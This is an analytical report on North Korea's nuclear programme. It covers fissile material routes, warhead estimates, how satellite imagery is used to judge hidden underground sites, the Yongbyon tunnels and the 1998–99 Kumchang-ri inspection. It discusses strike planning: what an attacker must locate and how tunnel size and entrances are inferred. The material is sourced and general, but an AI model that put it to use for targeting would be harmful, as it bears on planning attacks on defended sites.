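# Intelligence Gaps on Hidden North Korean Nuclear and Missile Sites, and What They Imply for Strikes on Concealed Programmes

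## North Korea's weapons programme and what an attacker would have to find

North Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) is one of nine states with nuclear weapons. It tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017 and makes its own bomb material, warheads and missiles. Foreign governments have watched the programme for more than forty years, mostly from a distance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, has had no inspectors in the country since 2009. Outsiders know far more than they did in the 1980s, "but mostly it is what they [the North Koreans] want us to know", the retired CIA analyst Torrey Froscher (2019) wrote in *North Korea's Nuclear Program*.

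These gaps limit what an attack on the programme could achieve, because an attacker can only target sites it has located and North Korea would keep whatever the attacker missed.

### Two routes to bomb material

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. North Korea makes both common kinds, plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU). Both are made from natural uranium, of which only about 0.7 per cent is the fissile isotope uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238.

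Plutonium is made in a reactor, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Operators then remove the spent fuel, let it cool and dissolve it in a reprocessing plant, which separates the plutonium chemically. North Korea does all of this at Yongbyon, a nuclear research centre north of the capital, Pyongyang, where the reactor is small and old. The Institute for Science and International Security considered four to six kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a reasonable estimate for the 2025 reprocessing campaign (*Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, 2025).

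The uranium route needs no reactor. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed, and the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, which raises the share of uranium-235 step by step. Uranium is classed as highly enriched at 20 per cent uranium-235 or more, and weapons normally use about 90 per cent. Specialists measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU), and a plant's capacity in SWU per year limits how much enriched uranium it can make.

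In June 2026 VERTIC, a London research group that works on arms-control verification, estimated North Korea's total enrichment capacity at about 90,900 SWU a year, enough to produce some 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New enrichment facility in North Korea*, 2026). The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly one bomb's worth, so this would supply thirteen or fourteen weapons a year. The 2025 plutonium campaign yielded less than the 8 kg that the agency counts as one weapon's worth of plutonium. Outsiders cannot see how many of the centrifuges run, or for how long, and real output may be well below capacity. Even at half capacity, though, uranium would now be by far the larger source of bomb material.

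### A short history

- April 1984: CIA analysts concluded that a reactor under construction at Yongbyon would be able to produce significant quantities of weapons-grade plutonium.
- December 1985: North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections.
- May 1992: the IAEA's director general led its first visit to Yongbyon. North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, and inspectors soon suspected that the true amount was larger.
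- 21 October 1994: the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant, and in return it was to get two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material.
- 2002–03: the agreement collapsed. Andrew Kim (2021), in *A Historical Review of the U.S. Intelligence Community's Role*, a former CIA officer's account, attributes the failure to the American discovery of a covert enrichment programme and to North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT.
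- October 2006: North Korea carried out its first nuclear test, in tunnels at Punggye-ri in the north-east.
- 2009: North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors, who have not returned.
- 3 September 2017: it carried out its sixth and most recent test, of what it called a hydrogen bomb. In 2018 it dynamited the entrances to two test tunnels, and in 2022 it began to restore tunnels at the site, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026).

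### How many weapons

No outsider has published a count of North Korean warheads. Analysts estimate how much plutonium and uranium the plants have made, divide by an assumed amount per weapon, and then guess what share of the material North Korea has turned into warheads. Such estimates have long been disputed. In November 1993 a US intelligence estimate reportedly gave a "better than even chance" that North Korea already had one or two weapons, but the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Froscher writes that three officials who had worked on the policy later dismissed the judgement as "precision without accuracy".

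The usual reference for the size of North Korea's arsenal is Kristensen and Korda (2026), *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They estimate that in January 2026 North Korea had about 60 assembled warheads and enough material for at least 90. They think nearly all are lower-yield, single-stage fission weapons and only a few are thermonuclear. They know of no public evidence that North Korea has a working warhead for an intercontinental missile.

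Other figures run from about 50 to 150:

- Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, spoke in April 2026 of "a few dozen warheads", as Euronews (2026) reported.
- President Trump said 57 in August 2026. Bruce Klingner, a former deputy head of the CIA's Korea branch, found the number surprisingly specific and possibly too low, in an interview that the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên summarised in *Chuyên gia Mỹ đánh giá năng lực hạt nhân của Triều Tiên*.
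- South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament a day after Trump's remark that the range was 80 to 120. He later explained that private research bodies had produced the figure and that the military could not confirm it, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026).
- Lee Sang-kyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute in Seoul, said 127 to 150 in November 2025, as StratNews Global reported in *Report Flags Alarming North Korea Nuke Surge*. His estimate starts from production rates and the recent growth of the plants, as Jung (2025) explained in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*.

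Ahn took his range from others, so it adds little separate evidence. Most of the real disagreement comes from the uranium. In an appendix to the SIPRI chapter, Friederike Frieß and three co-authors put the plutonium stock at about 40 kg and the HEU stock at anything from 330 to 1,860 kg at the start of 2025. At the IAEA's figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 per weapon, that HEU would make between 12 and 67 bombs. Even the top of that range, with the plutonium added, falls short of the 90 that Kristensen and Korda allow for, so they must assume less uranium per weapon, more production, or both. Less per weapon is quite plausible, because the 25 kg includes an allowance for losses in manufacture. The HEU range comes from extrapolating older studies and cannot reflect the capacity that North Korea has added since. Because the highest HEU estimate is five or six times the lowest, the estimated stock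 is a poor guide to how many warheads an attacker would have to find.

### The parts of the programme

An attacker would face sites for each stage of the programme, from mining uranium ore to putting a missile on its launcher. Some are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

- Material production takes in the uranium mine and mill at Pyongsan, the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and enrichment plants at Yongbyon and at Kangson, on the edge of Pyongyang. A reactor gives off heat and a reprocessing plant needs steam, both of which show from above, whereas a centrifuge hall uses modest power and can pass for an ordinary factory.
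- Weapon assembly and testing covers the workshops that shape the metal cores and surround them with conventional explosive, and the tunnels at Punggye-ri. Seismic stations around the world register a nuclear test within minutes, but an assembly workshop gives away almost nothing.
- Warhead storage is probably the least conspicuous part, because a warhead small enough for a missile fits into a lorry or a short tunnel.
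- Missile factories are large, and Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, tours them for the cameras, but from above they look much like other heavy engineering works.
- Missile bases have barracks, roads and tunnel entrances that satellites can photograph, though a picture of a tunnel entrance does not reveal what is inside.
- Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry, raise and fire a missile. They are easy to recognise on an open road and impossible to see from above inside a tunnel or a shed.

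North Korea also has many launchers. Kristensen and Korda list more than 100 for one medium-range missile, the Hwasong-7, and perhaps 50 for older short-range types, but give no number for most of the rest. Klingner pointed out that North Korea has also fired missiles from railway wagons, from submarines and from under the surface of a lake. It has fewer long-range missiles, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency counted 10 or fewer intercontinental missiles in 2025 but thought that North Korea could have 50 by 2035. Many of the shorter-range missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and because an attacker cannot tell which, it has to treat every such launcher as nuclear.

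### Where the knowledge comes from

Satellite photographs supply most of the public evidence, and the IAEA has relied on them and on published material since 2009. They can support fairly detailed inferences. In 2018, for example, the agency watched the steam plant that serves the reprocessing building and judged that it had not run long enough to process a full reactor core, Arab News reported. In the same report, the agency described its knowledge of the programme as limited and declining.

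Intercepted communications can reveal orders, names and movements, but governments rarely publish them, so outsiders cannot say how much they add. Purchases abroad can reveal a plant before anyone has seen it, and American analysts inferred the enrichment programme from such purchases. Defectors describe places and people from memory, with uneven reliability. Recruited agents seem to have been scarce. Donald Gregg, a former CIA station chief in Seoul, called North Korea the "longest running intelligence failure" in the history of American espionage, and Froscher explains that he meant the lack of human sources. Inspectors can take samples on site, and the IAEA's samples from Yongbyon exposed inconsistencies in North Korea's account of its plutonium.

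North Korean state media publish photographs of building interiors, which satellites cannot photograph. In 2026 the IAEA identified a new enrichment building at Yongbyon by comparing pictures of a visit by Kim with satellite images of the building's construction, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. However, North Korea chooses which pictures to release and blurs what it does not want seen.

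### Known, suspected, unlocated and undeclared sites

A site is known when good evidence establishes both its location and its function. The Yongbyon reactor meets that standard today, but its function took much longer to establish than its location. By 1984 the CIA had found the reactor and recognised its potential. In October 1986 its analysts thought it unlikely that North Korea would put a mainly military reactor at a known research centre, and in March 1989 they still allowed that it might be part of a civilian power programme.

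At a suspected site, the location is known but the function is inferred and disputed. American intelligence agencies had long suspected that Kangson, for example, was a secret enrichment plant, but in June 2024 Grossi still said publicly only that it shared features with the enrichment plant at Yongbyon, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *IAEA*. The suspicion about Kangson proved correct, but at Kumchang-ri, another suspected site, American visitors found empty tunnels.

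An unlocated site is a facility that analysts believe exists, because of purchases or other signs, but whose location they don't know. In November 2026 Kim visited a nuclear weapons research facility, and state media withheld its location. *Kim chce rozšíriť možnosti použitia jadrových zbraní* (24hod.sk, Slovakia, 2026) describes photographs of him walking past rows of objects that resembled warheads, with parts of the equipment blurred. *North Korea's Kim calls for further expansion of nuclear programme* (A News, 2026) also calls the facility unidentified. American or South Korean agencies may well know where it is without having said so, since a site can be unlocated for the public but known to a government.

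An undeclared site is one that North Korea has not reported to inspectors or negotiators. Foreign intelligence may already know about it, suspect it or have failed to locate it. The Yongbyon reactor was undeclared until 1992, eight years after the CIA had spotted its potential. American agencies watched Kangson while it was undeclared. In 1992 the United States gave the IAEA pictures of what appeared to be camouflaged nuclear waste sites near the reprocessing plant, which North Korea had left out of its declaration. The IAEA asked for special inspections there, because the waste would have helped to show how much plutonium North Korea had actually made. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. The United States had found those sites from above but lacked access to them. A press report about "undeclared" bases or plants therefore does not prove an intelligence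 failure.

### Two kinds of strike

The sites an attacker would have to find depend on the aim of the attack. A disarming strike is meant to destroy every weapon that North Korea could use in reply. Its targets are warheads, launchers and the bases and tunnels that shelter them. The reactor could be left standing, since it could not be used to retaliate. A delaying strike is meant to set the programme back, even if part of it survives. Its targets are the enrichment plants, the reactor, the reprocessing building and the factories, which are fixed in place and take years to rebuild.

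The target list is the set of sites that the attacker has located and would strike, and its completeness is the share of important sites that it includes. A disarming strike needs completeness very close to 100 per cent. If North Korea has 60 warheads and the attacker destroys 58, or 97 per cent, North Korea can still retaliate with the other two. A delaying strike tolerates gaps better, although a single enrichment plant missing from the list would keep producing at its usual rate.

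In the early 1990s, a strike to delay North Korea's nuclear programme would have come closer to disarming the country. It had at most one or two weapons, and its plutonium production ran through a single complex that American satellites had already photographed. A strike that only delayed the programme today would leave the government with dozens of warheads. A 2013 law provides for retaliation on the leader's final order, and a September 2022 law sets out the conditions for nuclear use, which some analysts read as lowering the threshold. Even an attacker who wanted only to destroy centrifuges would therefore have to consider where the warheads are.

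## What satellites can and cannot show about an underground site

Many of the sites an attacker would have to find are inside hills. A satellite can photograph only what is on the surface: the entrances, the roads and cables that serve them, and the excavated rock. Analysts infer what lies inside from these signs, but nearly every sign has an ordinary explanation as well as a military one.

*Deeply Buried Facilities* (Sepp, 2000), a study by a US Air Force officer, divides underground facilities into two classes. A "cut-and-cover" facility is a structure placed in a dug hole and covered with earth, seldom deeper than about 30 metres. Sepp thought that conventional bombs could destroy these. The other class, tunnels driven deep into rock, is harder to destroy.

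### Entrances and excavated rock

An entrance is often the first thing an analyst finds, and its width limits what can pass through. Mines, road tunnels and civil-defence shelters have entrances too. Builders can hide an entrance under netting or vegetation, or build a dummy elsewhere. Radar may be able to detect an entrance under netting, because some of the signal travels down the tunnel and returns late. In *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, a report by the JASON group of scientists who advise the US government, Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999) proposed a way of processing radar data to pick out that delay, but they had tried it only in a computer simulation.

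Two entrances in the same hill suggest a tunnel between them. Jacob Bogle, who maps North Korea from commercial satellite images, warns in *The Largest Underground Sites in North Korea* (2022) that the entrances don't show whether the tunnel is a single passage or a network of passages on several floors.

The excavated rock, called spoil, is a better guide to size. An analyst estimates the volume of the heaps from their width and height, allows for the extra room that broken rock takes up, and divides by an assumed ceiling height to get the floor area. At Sonjesan, a hill site of unknown purpose north-east of Pyongyang, Bogle estimated at least 100,000 cubic metres of spoil. If that is the volume of the loose heaps, and blasting swelled the rock by half, the excavated space is about 67,000 cubic metres, which would give some 13,000 square metres of floor with five-metre ceilings. Bogle's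 other method, drawing a rectangle through the site's four entrances, gives 95,700 square metres, about seven times as much. Crews may have carted some of the spoil away, or the rectangle may include rock that they never dug.

Many North Korean sites have no heaps of excavated rock because the builders removed the debris to hide how much they had dug. Builders can also reuse the debris, as at Hagap, a large tunnel complex in the north, where they laid it as the foundation of an access road. Large heaps can also come from coal or gold mines that have no military purpose.

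### Roads, cables, water, air and guards

- Roads and railways show what size of vehicle the builders expected. The wide approach roads at one complex beside the Taedong River would suit missile launchers, but they would suit heavy artillery equally well, and a large overhead crane there led Bogle to suggest storage and maintenance. Operators can move vehicles at night or under cloud, when ordinary cameras see nothing.
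- A power line running to a tunnel mouth suggests equipment inside. Mines and factories need power as well, and builders can bury the cable. Sensors fixed to a line could record when machines run and what kind they are, Happer and colleagues thought, but someone has to get the sensors there.
- Water matters most for anything that gives off a lot of heat. An underground reactor would have to shed its heat somewhere, usually into a river, so pumping stations or a warm outflow would support that suspicion. Factories and barracks take water too, and a plant can draw it unseen from an aquifer.
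- Ventilation shafts indicate that people or machines work below, as they also do in a mine. Builders can draw air through the entrances instead, mix cool air into the exhaust, or put heaters in dummy vents, as Sepp describes.
- Guards and fences mark a place as important to someone, which could mean ammunition or a leader's villa. Their absence is weak evidence of innocence. CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found that North Korea's missile bases often have only a basic checkpoint, because they sit in narrow dead-end valleys.
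- The unit doing the digging can tie a site to the nuclear programme if it has worked on nuclear sites before. Photographs seldom identify a unit, so this clue usually has to come from intercepted messages or from people. The army also builds flats, roads and resorts, and the authorities could give sensitive work to an unfamiliar unit.

### Heat and change over time

Machines warm the air and, if they are close enough to the surface, the ground above them. CSIS has used two years of thermal images from Landsat 8 and 9 to follow the reactors, reprocessing building and centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, all of which are surface buildings. Each Landsat thermal measurement covers a square about 100 metres across, so the heat from a single vent barely registers, and deep rock completely hides the heat of an underground hall. Exhaust air also makes the view behind it shimmer. Happer and colleagues calculated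 that an observer three kilometres away could easily detect this shimmer with a lens six centimetres wide. But the method needs a distant background, so it works from the ground and hardly at all from overhead.

Repeated pictures are usually more useful than one good picture because they show when digging began, how fast the spoil grew and whether anyone still uses the road. Radar can also measure how far the ground has sunk by comparing two passes over the same place. At Willington Quay in England, the surface above a tunnel 4.25 metres wide and 13.4 metres deep in clay sank 2.2 centimetres in 23 days and 8 centimetres in 504 days. Radar could detect either amount, but that tunnel was shallow and in soft ground. One driven deep into granite would leave little or nothing to measure.

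Hiding a site from every sensor at once is difficult. Sepp describes a grid of lights over a target, tuned to match its surroundings, which would be hidden in satellite images that record several colour bands but obvious in a sharp black-and-white image taken from an angle. Analysts therefore look for combinations of signs. At Kyongje-dong, in the south-west, two bunkers have entrances 40 metres wide and large concrete pads in front. CSIS noted that many North Korean sites have large pads or large underground spaces, but few have both and are also small and isolated. Its analysts therefore judged the site most likely to be a reserve base for helicopters. In October 2020 farmers were drying crops on the pads, which fits a reserve base and an abandoned one about equally well.

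### Ordinary reasons for digging

In August 1998, American newspapers reported a suspected secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, where visitors later found empty tunnels. C. Kenneth Quinones (1998), a former North Korea desk officer at the US State Department, argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that tunnelling was normal in North Korea and could have innocent explanations. The military remembered the American bombing of the Korean War and had put many factories and most military installations underground. At Unsan he had seen a big tunnelling project that was a gold mine. At the mountain resort of Myohyang-san, thousands of workers had been digging since 1994, leaving huge piles of crushed granite, to make a hall for gifts from foreign dignitaries to Kim Jong Il.

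Satellite images of the gift hall would have shown a large workforce, a big entrance and a lot of spoil, all of which would count as evidence at a suspected nuclear site. Quinones's examples don't rule out nuclear work in any particular tunnel, but they make it less likely that an unexplained tunnel is nuclear. If five of 2,500 underground sites housed nuclear work, and some sign appeared at all five and at one in fifty of the others, an analyst relying on that sign would pick out about 55 sites. About 50 of them would be false alarms.

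### How many underground facilities

Published counts for North Korea run from about 2,500 to 14,000, and they measure different things.

- Bogle gives more than 2,500 sites, all publicly verified and mostly visible in commercial images. They are chiefly artillery positions, factories, stores, air bases and missile bases.
- A US figure of 6,000 to 8,000 became public in 2015 through Major Park Sung-man, a South Korean special forces officer writing in a military journal, as Stars and Stripes (2015) reported. It includes shelters under empty buildings. Park wrote that the Americans depended entirely on defectors' statements and memories, which might be wrong.
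- The figure of 14,000 is the highest that Bogle mentions, without saying who produced it. He says that it would have to include civilian bomb shelters and covered bunkers that are not really underground.

Bomb shelters beneath apartment blocks explain much of the gap, since defectors know about them but satellites cannot pick them out. What is counted matters just as much. In *More Underground Facilities Near Yongbyon* (2020), Bogle wrote of "scores" of underground facilities and hundreds of smaller tunnel systems. The article appeared on 38 North, a website on North Korea run by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. Two years later he gave the much larger figure, which had artillery sites as one of its main categories.

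Worldwide figures are no more consistent. Happer and colleagues wrote in 1999 of "hundreds" of underground installations. A US Army manual from November 2019 put the number of known subterranean facilities at more than 10,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Life Underground*. If the army used the same definition as the American estimate that Park reported, North Korea alone would have well over half of them. In its 2021 report on North Korea, the US Defense Intelligence Agency called the country's complex of hardened sites "the largest and most fortified", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. None of these figures is a count of the sites that belong to the nuclear programme, which is the number an attacker needs.

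### Location, function and layout

An attacker has to learn where a site is, what it is for, and how deep and extensive it is. Satellites are best at showing where a site is, and they provide clues to its purpose. Outsiders have known about Hagap since 1998, for example, but some analysts think it is an enrichment plant and others think it is an archive for the state's most valued documents. Bogle leans slightly towards the archive, partly because builders were also at work under the gift exhibition eight kilometres away. One tunnel can also serve two purposes, and Bogle reports a belief that the aircraft factory at Panghyon, near Kusong, once stored as many as 300 centrifuges.

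A site's layout can stay unknown even when its location and function are clear. Onchon, for example, is an air base with an underground runway. Bogle puts its underground area at 51,800 square metres if the tunnels simply join up, and at roughly 160,000 if they branch.

This matters because a bomb has to reach the right part of the mountain. Sepp cites a design rule that an entry tunnel 500 times as long as it is wide will absorb the blast from an explosion at its mouth. By that rule, a tunnel 16 feet wide, enough for most construction machinery, would be 8,000 feet (about 2.4 kilometres) long. An attacker who knows only the entrance would have to search a circle of nearly 19 square kilometres, or half of that if the tunnel does not double back. Sepp adds that a facility may survive a bomb that misses by 50 feet (about 15 metres). The full search circle has the same area as some 25,000 circles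 of that radius.

Terrain would narrow the search for a chamber, since builders want thick rock above them, and a chamber is larger than a single point on the map. Depth is a separate problem. Studies from the early 1960s that Sepp cites treat a chamber with 600 metres of rock on every side as practically invulnerable. Far less rock would stop most conventional bombs.

Attackers can bomb the entrances instead, provided they have found them all. Satellite images can help them find entrances and see how exposed each one is. At Hoejung-ni, a missile base near the Chinese border, CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea* describes an entrance so close to a stream that there is no practical room for a protective bank of earth. Blocking the entrances may be enough for a strike meant to delay. In a disarming strike, it would keep warheads and launchers out of use only until crews dug them out or used an exit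 the attacker had missed.

Instruments that could map a chamber must be much closer to it than a satellite is. Happer and colleagues put the working range of seismic imaging at about 100 metres. They calculated that a gravity sensor 100 metres above the ground could detect a tunnel ten metres wide and 45 metres down, but this would mean flying low over a defended site. Vibration sensors in solid rock would have to lie within 200 to 600 metres of the machines to record the highest frequencies, which locate the machines most precisely.

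Tunnels are hard to find even with ground access. Between 1974 and 1990, South Korean and American teams with hundreds of personnel, fleets of drilling rigs and seismic listening posts found four infiltration tunnels under the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. Defectors said that about a dozen were complete by the 1970s. North Korean troops had fired artillery nearby to cover the sound of blasting. Most of the discoveries came from defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. A plant with roads and a workforce should be easier to detect than tunnels designed to leave no trace in the south. However, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Geophysical Signatures for Underground Structures* describes current detection as relying on "random tips and human intelligence", and presents a project to look for voids by analysing existing seismic and gravity data together.

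### The underground areas at Yongbyon

In September 2019, 38 North's *Underground Areas Identified at the Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* described two tunnel complexes near Yongbyon, the best-watched nuclear site in the country. The larger lies directly across the Kuryong River from the reactor. Its spoil heaps already appear in Google Earth's oldest image of the area, from April 2002, so the archive cannot show when the digging began. 38 North judged that this complex probably connects with a road tunnel linking the reactor area to the reprocessing and enrichment plants.

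Quinones may have watched part of this work. While living at Yongbyon in 1995 and 1996, he heard loud explosions inside the mountain at Yaksan and saw soldiers, labourers and growing piles of rock just across the river. Even from a few hundred metres away, he had to guess what the work was for. He concluded that the men were making shelters for anti-aircraft guns, missiles and crews, partly because nobody hid the work. That reason is weak, since the reactor was also in plain view. His better reason was that new air-defence positions were going up on the surrounding hills at the time.

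Crews dug the first tunnel of the smaller complex between April 2005 and April 2006, in a hillside near Yaksan just inside the security perimeter. By 2010 they had added two more, with a service road joining the three entrances and at least one power or utility line apparently running to the third. Between 2013 and 2019 vegetation covered the whole complex, which 38 North took to be camouflage. The spoil heaps at the two complexes had also become far less obvious. An analyst with only the 2019 image could easily have missed the tunnels visible in older images.

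In 2013 a defector had named Yaksan as one of the places where North Korea had underground spaces for hiding materials and laboratory equipment from inspectors. The match gives his account some support, but 38 North had difficulty finding any entrance at the exact spots on his maps. It also could not find the underground enrichment plant that a South Korean newspaper had placed at Bungang, the workers' district beside the research centre. The newspaper's text put the plant to the north-east, but its map put it to the north-west. Pabian, who wrote the 2019 analysis, would not name a purpose for either complex because nobody could determine one remotely. The power line shows only that something inside may use electricity, and North Korea would have reason to camouflage an air-defence bunker as well as a nuclear store.

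Bogle's 2020 article for 38 North described another tunnel, this one at Bungang, in a hill only about 24 metres high. Excavation began in 2004, and by late 2006 the site had an entrance ten metres wide and three small structures jutting from the hillside about 100 metres to the east. The structures were gone by 2011. By late 2014 the access road was fenced off and a block stood in front of the entrance, and in February 2020 undisturbed snow lay there. Bogle saw no dedicated power lines or vents, which counts against a large plant, but he pointed out that the site could draw on the local grid and take in air through the entrance. Storage or civil defence would explain the tunnel equally well.

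In 2019, American and North Korean negotiators reportedly discussed a suspected enrichment plant in this area, but Bogle thought it unlikely that they meant a tunnel with so little activity. He suggested that the verification rules in any future agreement on Yongbyon might have to cover this site and others found nearby.

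## Checking a suspected site on the ground: Kumchang-ri, 1998-2000

Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni) is in north-western North Korea, near Kusong. In 1998 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) concluded that North Korea was building a secret reactor and reprocessing plant in tunnels there. In May 1999 fourteen Americans spent three days at the site and found the tunnels unfinished and empty. Outsiders can seldom check such an inference in person, so the case is useful to anyone drawing up a target list from similar evidence.

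### What analysts could see

Suspicion about the site built up over years. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellite photographs from 1989 showed tunnels and pipelines under construction. The crews dug out so much earth that some analysts thought the space could hold a reactor, a reprocessing plant or both. They were also building dams, which together with a pipeline could supply a reactor with cooling water. Analysts became more suspicious when they learned that the same military construction unit had built the Yongbyon complex.

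*Kumchangni*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), includes further details from South Korean reports. They described a 3,000-volt wire, presumably a fence, around an artificial lake, and a large military force guarding the area. They put the excavation at 400,000 cubic metres, about six times the volume suggested by the spoil heaps at Sonjesan. That would have been enough for a 200-megawatt-class graphite reactor.

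In October 1998 Kim Deog-ryong, an opposition member of South Korea's parliament, claimed that the plant would start up in 2002 or 2003 and that the North would soon make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. He cited the elite engineers working there, the electric wiring and the dam as proof. An underground arms factory would also need engineers and wiring, and probably water.

### How the DIA got from tunnels to a reactor

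While the Agreed Framework kept the Yongbyon plants frozen under IAEA inspection, American intelligence agencies began looking for secret work elsewhere. Froscher calls this a fundamentally different and harder job, because analysts were searching unknown places for activities they only suspected, instead of monitoring a known complex.

The DIA was sure that hidden nuclear sites existed. By 1994 at the latest it had judged that the North would continue its weapons programme "despite any agreement it signs to the contrary". If the North still wanted plutonium while its declared plants stood idle under inspection, it would need another reactor and another reprocessing plant, and it would want to hide them. At Kumchang-ri the DIA saw a hole that seemed big enough, a water supply, electricity, guards and the people who had built Yongbyon.

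Sandy Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, later recalled that the agency was "adamant". Its analysts told him that they could see roads typical of such a facility and that the hole was perfectly suited to a reactor. Mike Chinoy, who interviewed Berger for a book on the crisis, reported this in a CNN article. Charles "Jack" Pritchard, a former army intelligence officer who became deputy head of the American team negotiating with North Korea, said the DIA had decided early that there was no other explanation. His account comes from a newspaper article quoted in *David Sanger* (2005), a post by the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis on the blog Arms Control Wonk.

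If crews were already digging in 1989, North Korea began the site five years before it agreed to freeze Yongbyon, so it cannot have originally planned the site as a replacement for the frozen plants. It could have changed the purpose later. The 1989 date is also not very secure, since NTI relies on a 2001 South Korean magazine article for this part of its account.

The CIA and other agencies were more sceptical. A senior Clinton administration official, whom Chinoy does not name, could "easily see innocent explanations" for virtually all of the evidence. But a former senior analyst quoted in the same newspaper article remembered the other agencies admitting that they had no better explanation than the DIA's. The lack of an alternative strengthened the DIA's case more than it should have, since analysts cannot identify the purpose of many North Korean tunnels.

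### The leak

On 17 August 1998 the New York Times reported the suspicion on its front page, under a headline that called the site an "A-bomb plant". According to a summary in NAPSNet (1998), the Nautilus Institute's daily news digest, unnamed officials told the reporter, David Sanger, that thousands of workers were digging into a mountainside and that intelligence agencies believed North Korea intended to build a reactor and a reprocessing centre inside it. Estimates of the time needed to finish ranged from two to six years. The officials said North Korea had not technically broken the Agreed Framework, because there was no evidence that it had begun pouring cement for either plant.

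The story placed the site 25 miles north-east of Yongbyon, but Kumchang-ri is to the north-west. In one of the better-known rebuttals, Quinones wrote that October that he had flown very close to the reported location in a North Korean helicopter in 1997 and had seen nothing unusual. He had flown over the wrong district, so his observation has no bearing on Kumchang-ri.

Officials played the story down almost at once. One senior defence official said the site could be "a big underground parking garage", according to NAPSNet, and the White House said North Korea was still complying with the agreement. But the administration was divided. In a wire report in the Los Angeles Times, *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*, one official said the construction broke the agreement and others said it did not. The agreement prohibited new graphite reactors and related facilities,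 so whether the construction broke it depended on what North Korea meant to put in the tunnels.

The leak quickly caused political damage. Larry Niksch, an Asia specialist at the Congressional Research Service, warned that Congress might stop paying for the Agreed Framework. Henry Sokolski, who ran a non-proliferation group in Washington, called it outrageous that the administration had asked for the money while knowing about the site. In October Congress made further funding conditional on the appointment of a senior envoy to review North Korea policy, and in November Clinton chose William Perry, a former defence secretary, according to Higgins's chronology in *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*. Congress was not reacting only to the leak. Two weeks after the story appeared, North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan's main island, which would have alarmed Congress in any case.

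### The price of a visit

Quinones had argued that the best way to settle the matter was to visit the site. If North Korea refused, he wrote, it would be time to worry. In talks with the United States in December 1998, North Korean officials said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. In February 1999 the U.S. State Department said that the United States required more than one visit.

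They reached agreement in New York on 16 March 1999. The Americans could see the whole site, in the manner they thought necessary, and could come back. North Korea dropped the demand for cash. What it received instead varies from one account to the next, partly because the accounts count different things:

- One million tons of grain is what North Korea asked for when talks resumed in late February. It did not get that much.
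- 100,000 tons is the aid tied most closely to the deal. Chinoy calls it 100,000 tons of potatoes, but he seems to have merged two halves of one project. GAO's *Foreign Assistance*, a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, explains that the United States gave 100,000 tons of emergency food to labourers on public works, while a group of American charities supplied seed potatoes. The first harvest came to about 3,000 tons of mostly poor potatoes, against a possible 8,400 to 12,600.
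- 400,000 tons is a separate donation that Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, announced on 17 May 1999 in response to an appeal by the UN World Food Programme, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). Froscher gives this figure as the price of the visit.
- 500,000 tons is what the United States pledged through the same UN programme in 1998, while it was already negotiating over the site. The Arms Control Association also mentions press reports of a confidential document promising another 500,000 tons in 1999 in exchange for the inspections.
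- 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, is NTI's figure for the food that reached North Korea after the inspection, through the World Food Programme and other bodies. It comes from South Korean magazine articles of 2001 and 2002.

The donations of March and May 1999 add up to exactly 500,000 tons, which fits the reported secret pledge. That is also the amount given the year before, so Washington may simply have given the same amount again. The NTI figure is the weakest of these because it implies a price of $500 a ton, well above what wheat or rice cost in 1999. Its total value also equals North Korea's opening demand, so someone may have worked backwards from that demand.

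American officials denied trading food for access. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, said that food aid depended only on need, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported. Benjamin Gilman, the Republican who chaired the House committee on international relations, said that the agreement "smacks of a 'food-for-access' deal". Albright announced the largest donation the day before the team set out, so it is hard to believe the two were unconnected. But there was a famine and the United States was already the main donor, so it would probably have sent much of this food even if there had been no tunnel to inspect.

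North Korea's haggling was poor evidence of guilt. An analyst who inferred from its demand for $300 million that it had something to hide at Kumchang-ri would have been wrong. In 1993 it had refused outright to let inspectors visit the suspected waste sites at Yongbyon, where the grounds for suspicion were much stronger.

### Inside the tunnels

The State Department's report on the visit, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), gives the team's schedule and methods. The fourteen members, including technical experts, arrived in North Korea on 18 May. They started work at the site on 20 May with an orientation tour led by the local official in charge, then spent two days underground. They crossed the tunnels several times, following their own plan at their own pace. North Korea let them measure and film every underground area of the main complex and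 photograph the agreed supporting buildings on the surface. They finished on the evening of 22 May and went over their data with North Korean officials before leaving.

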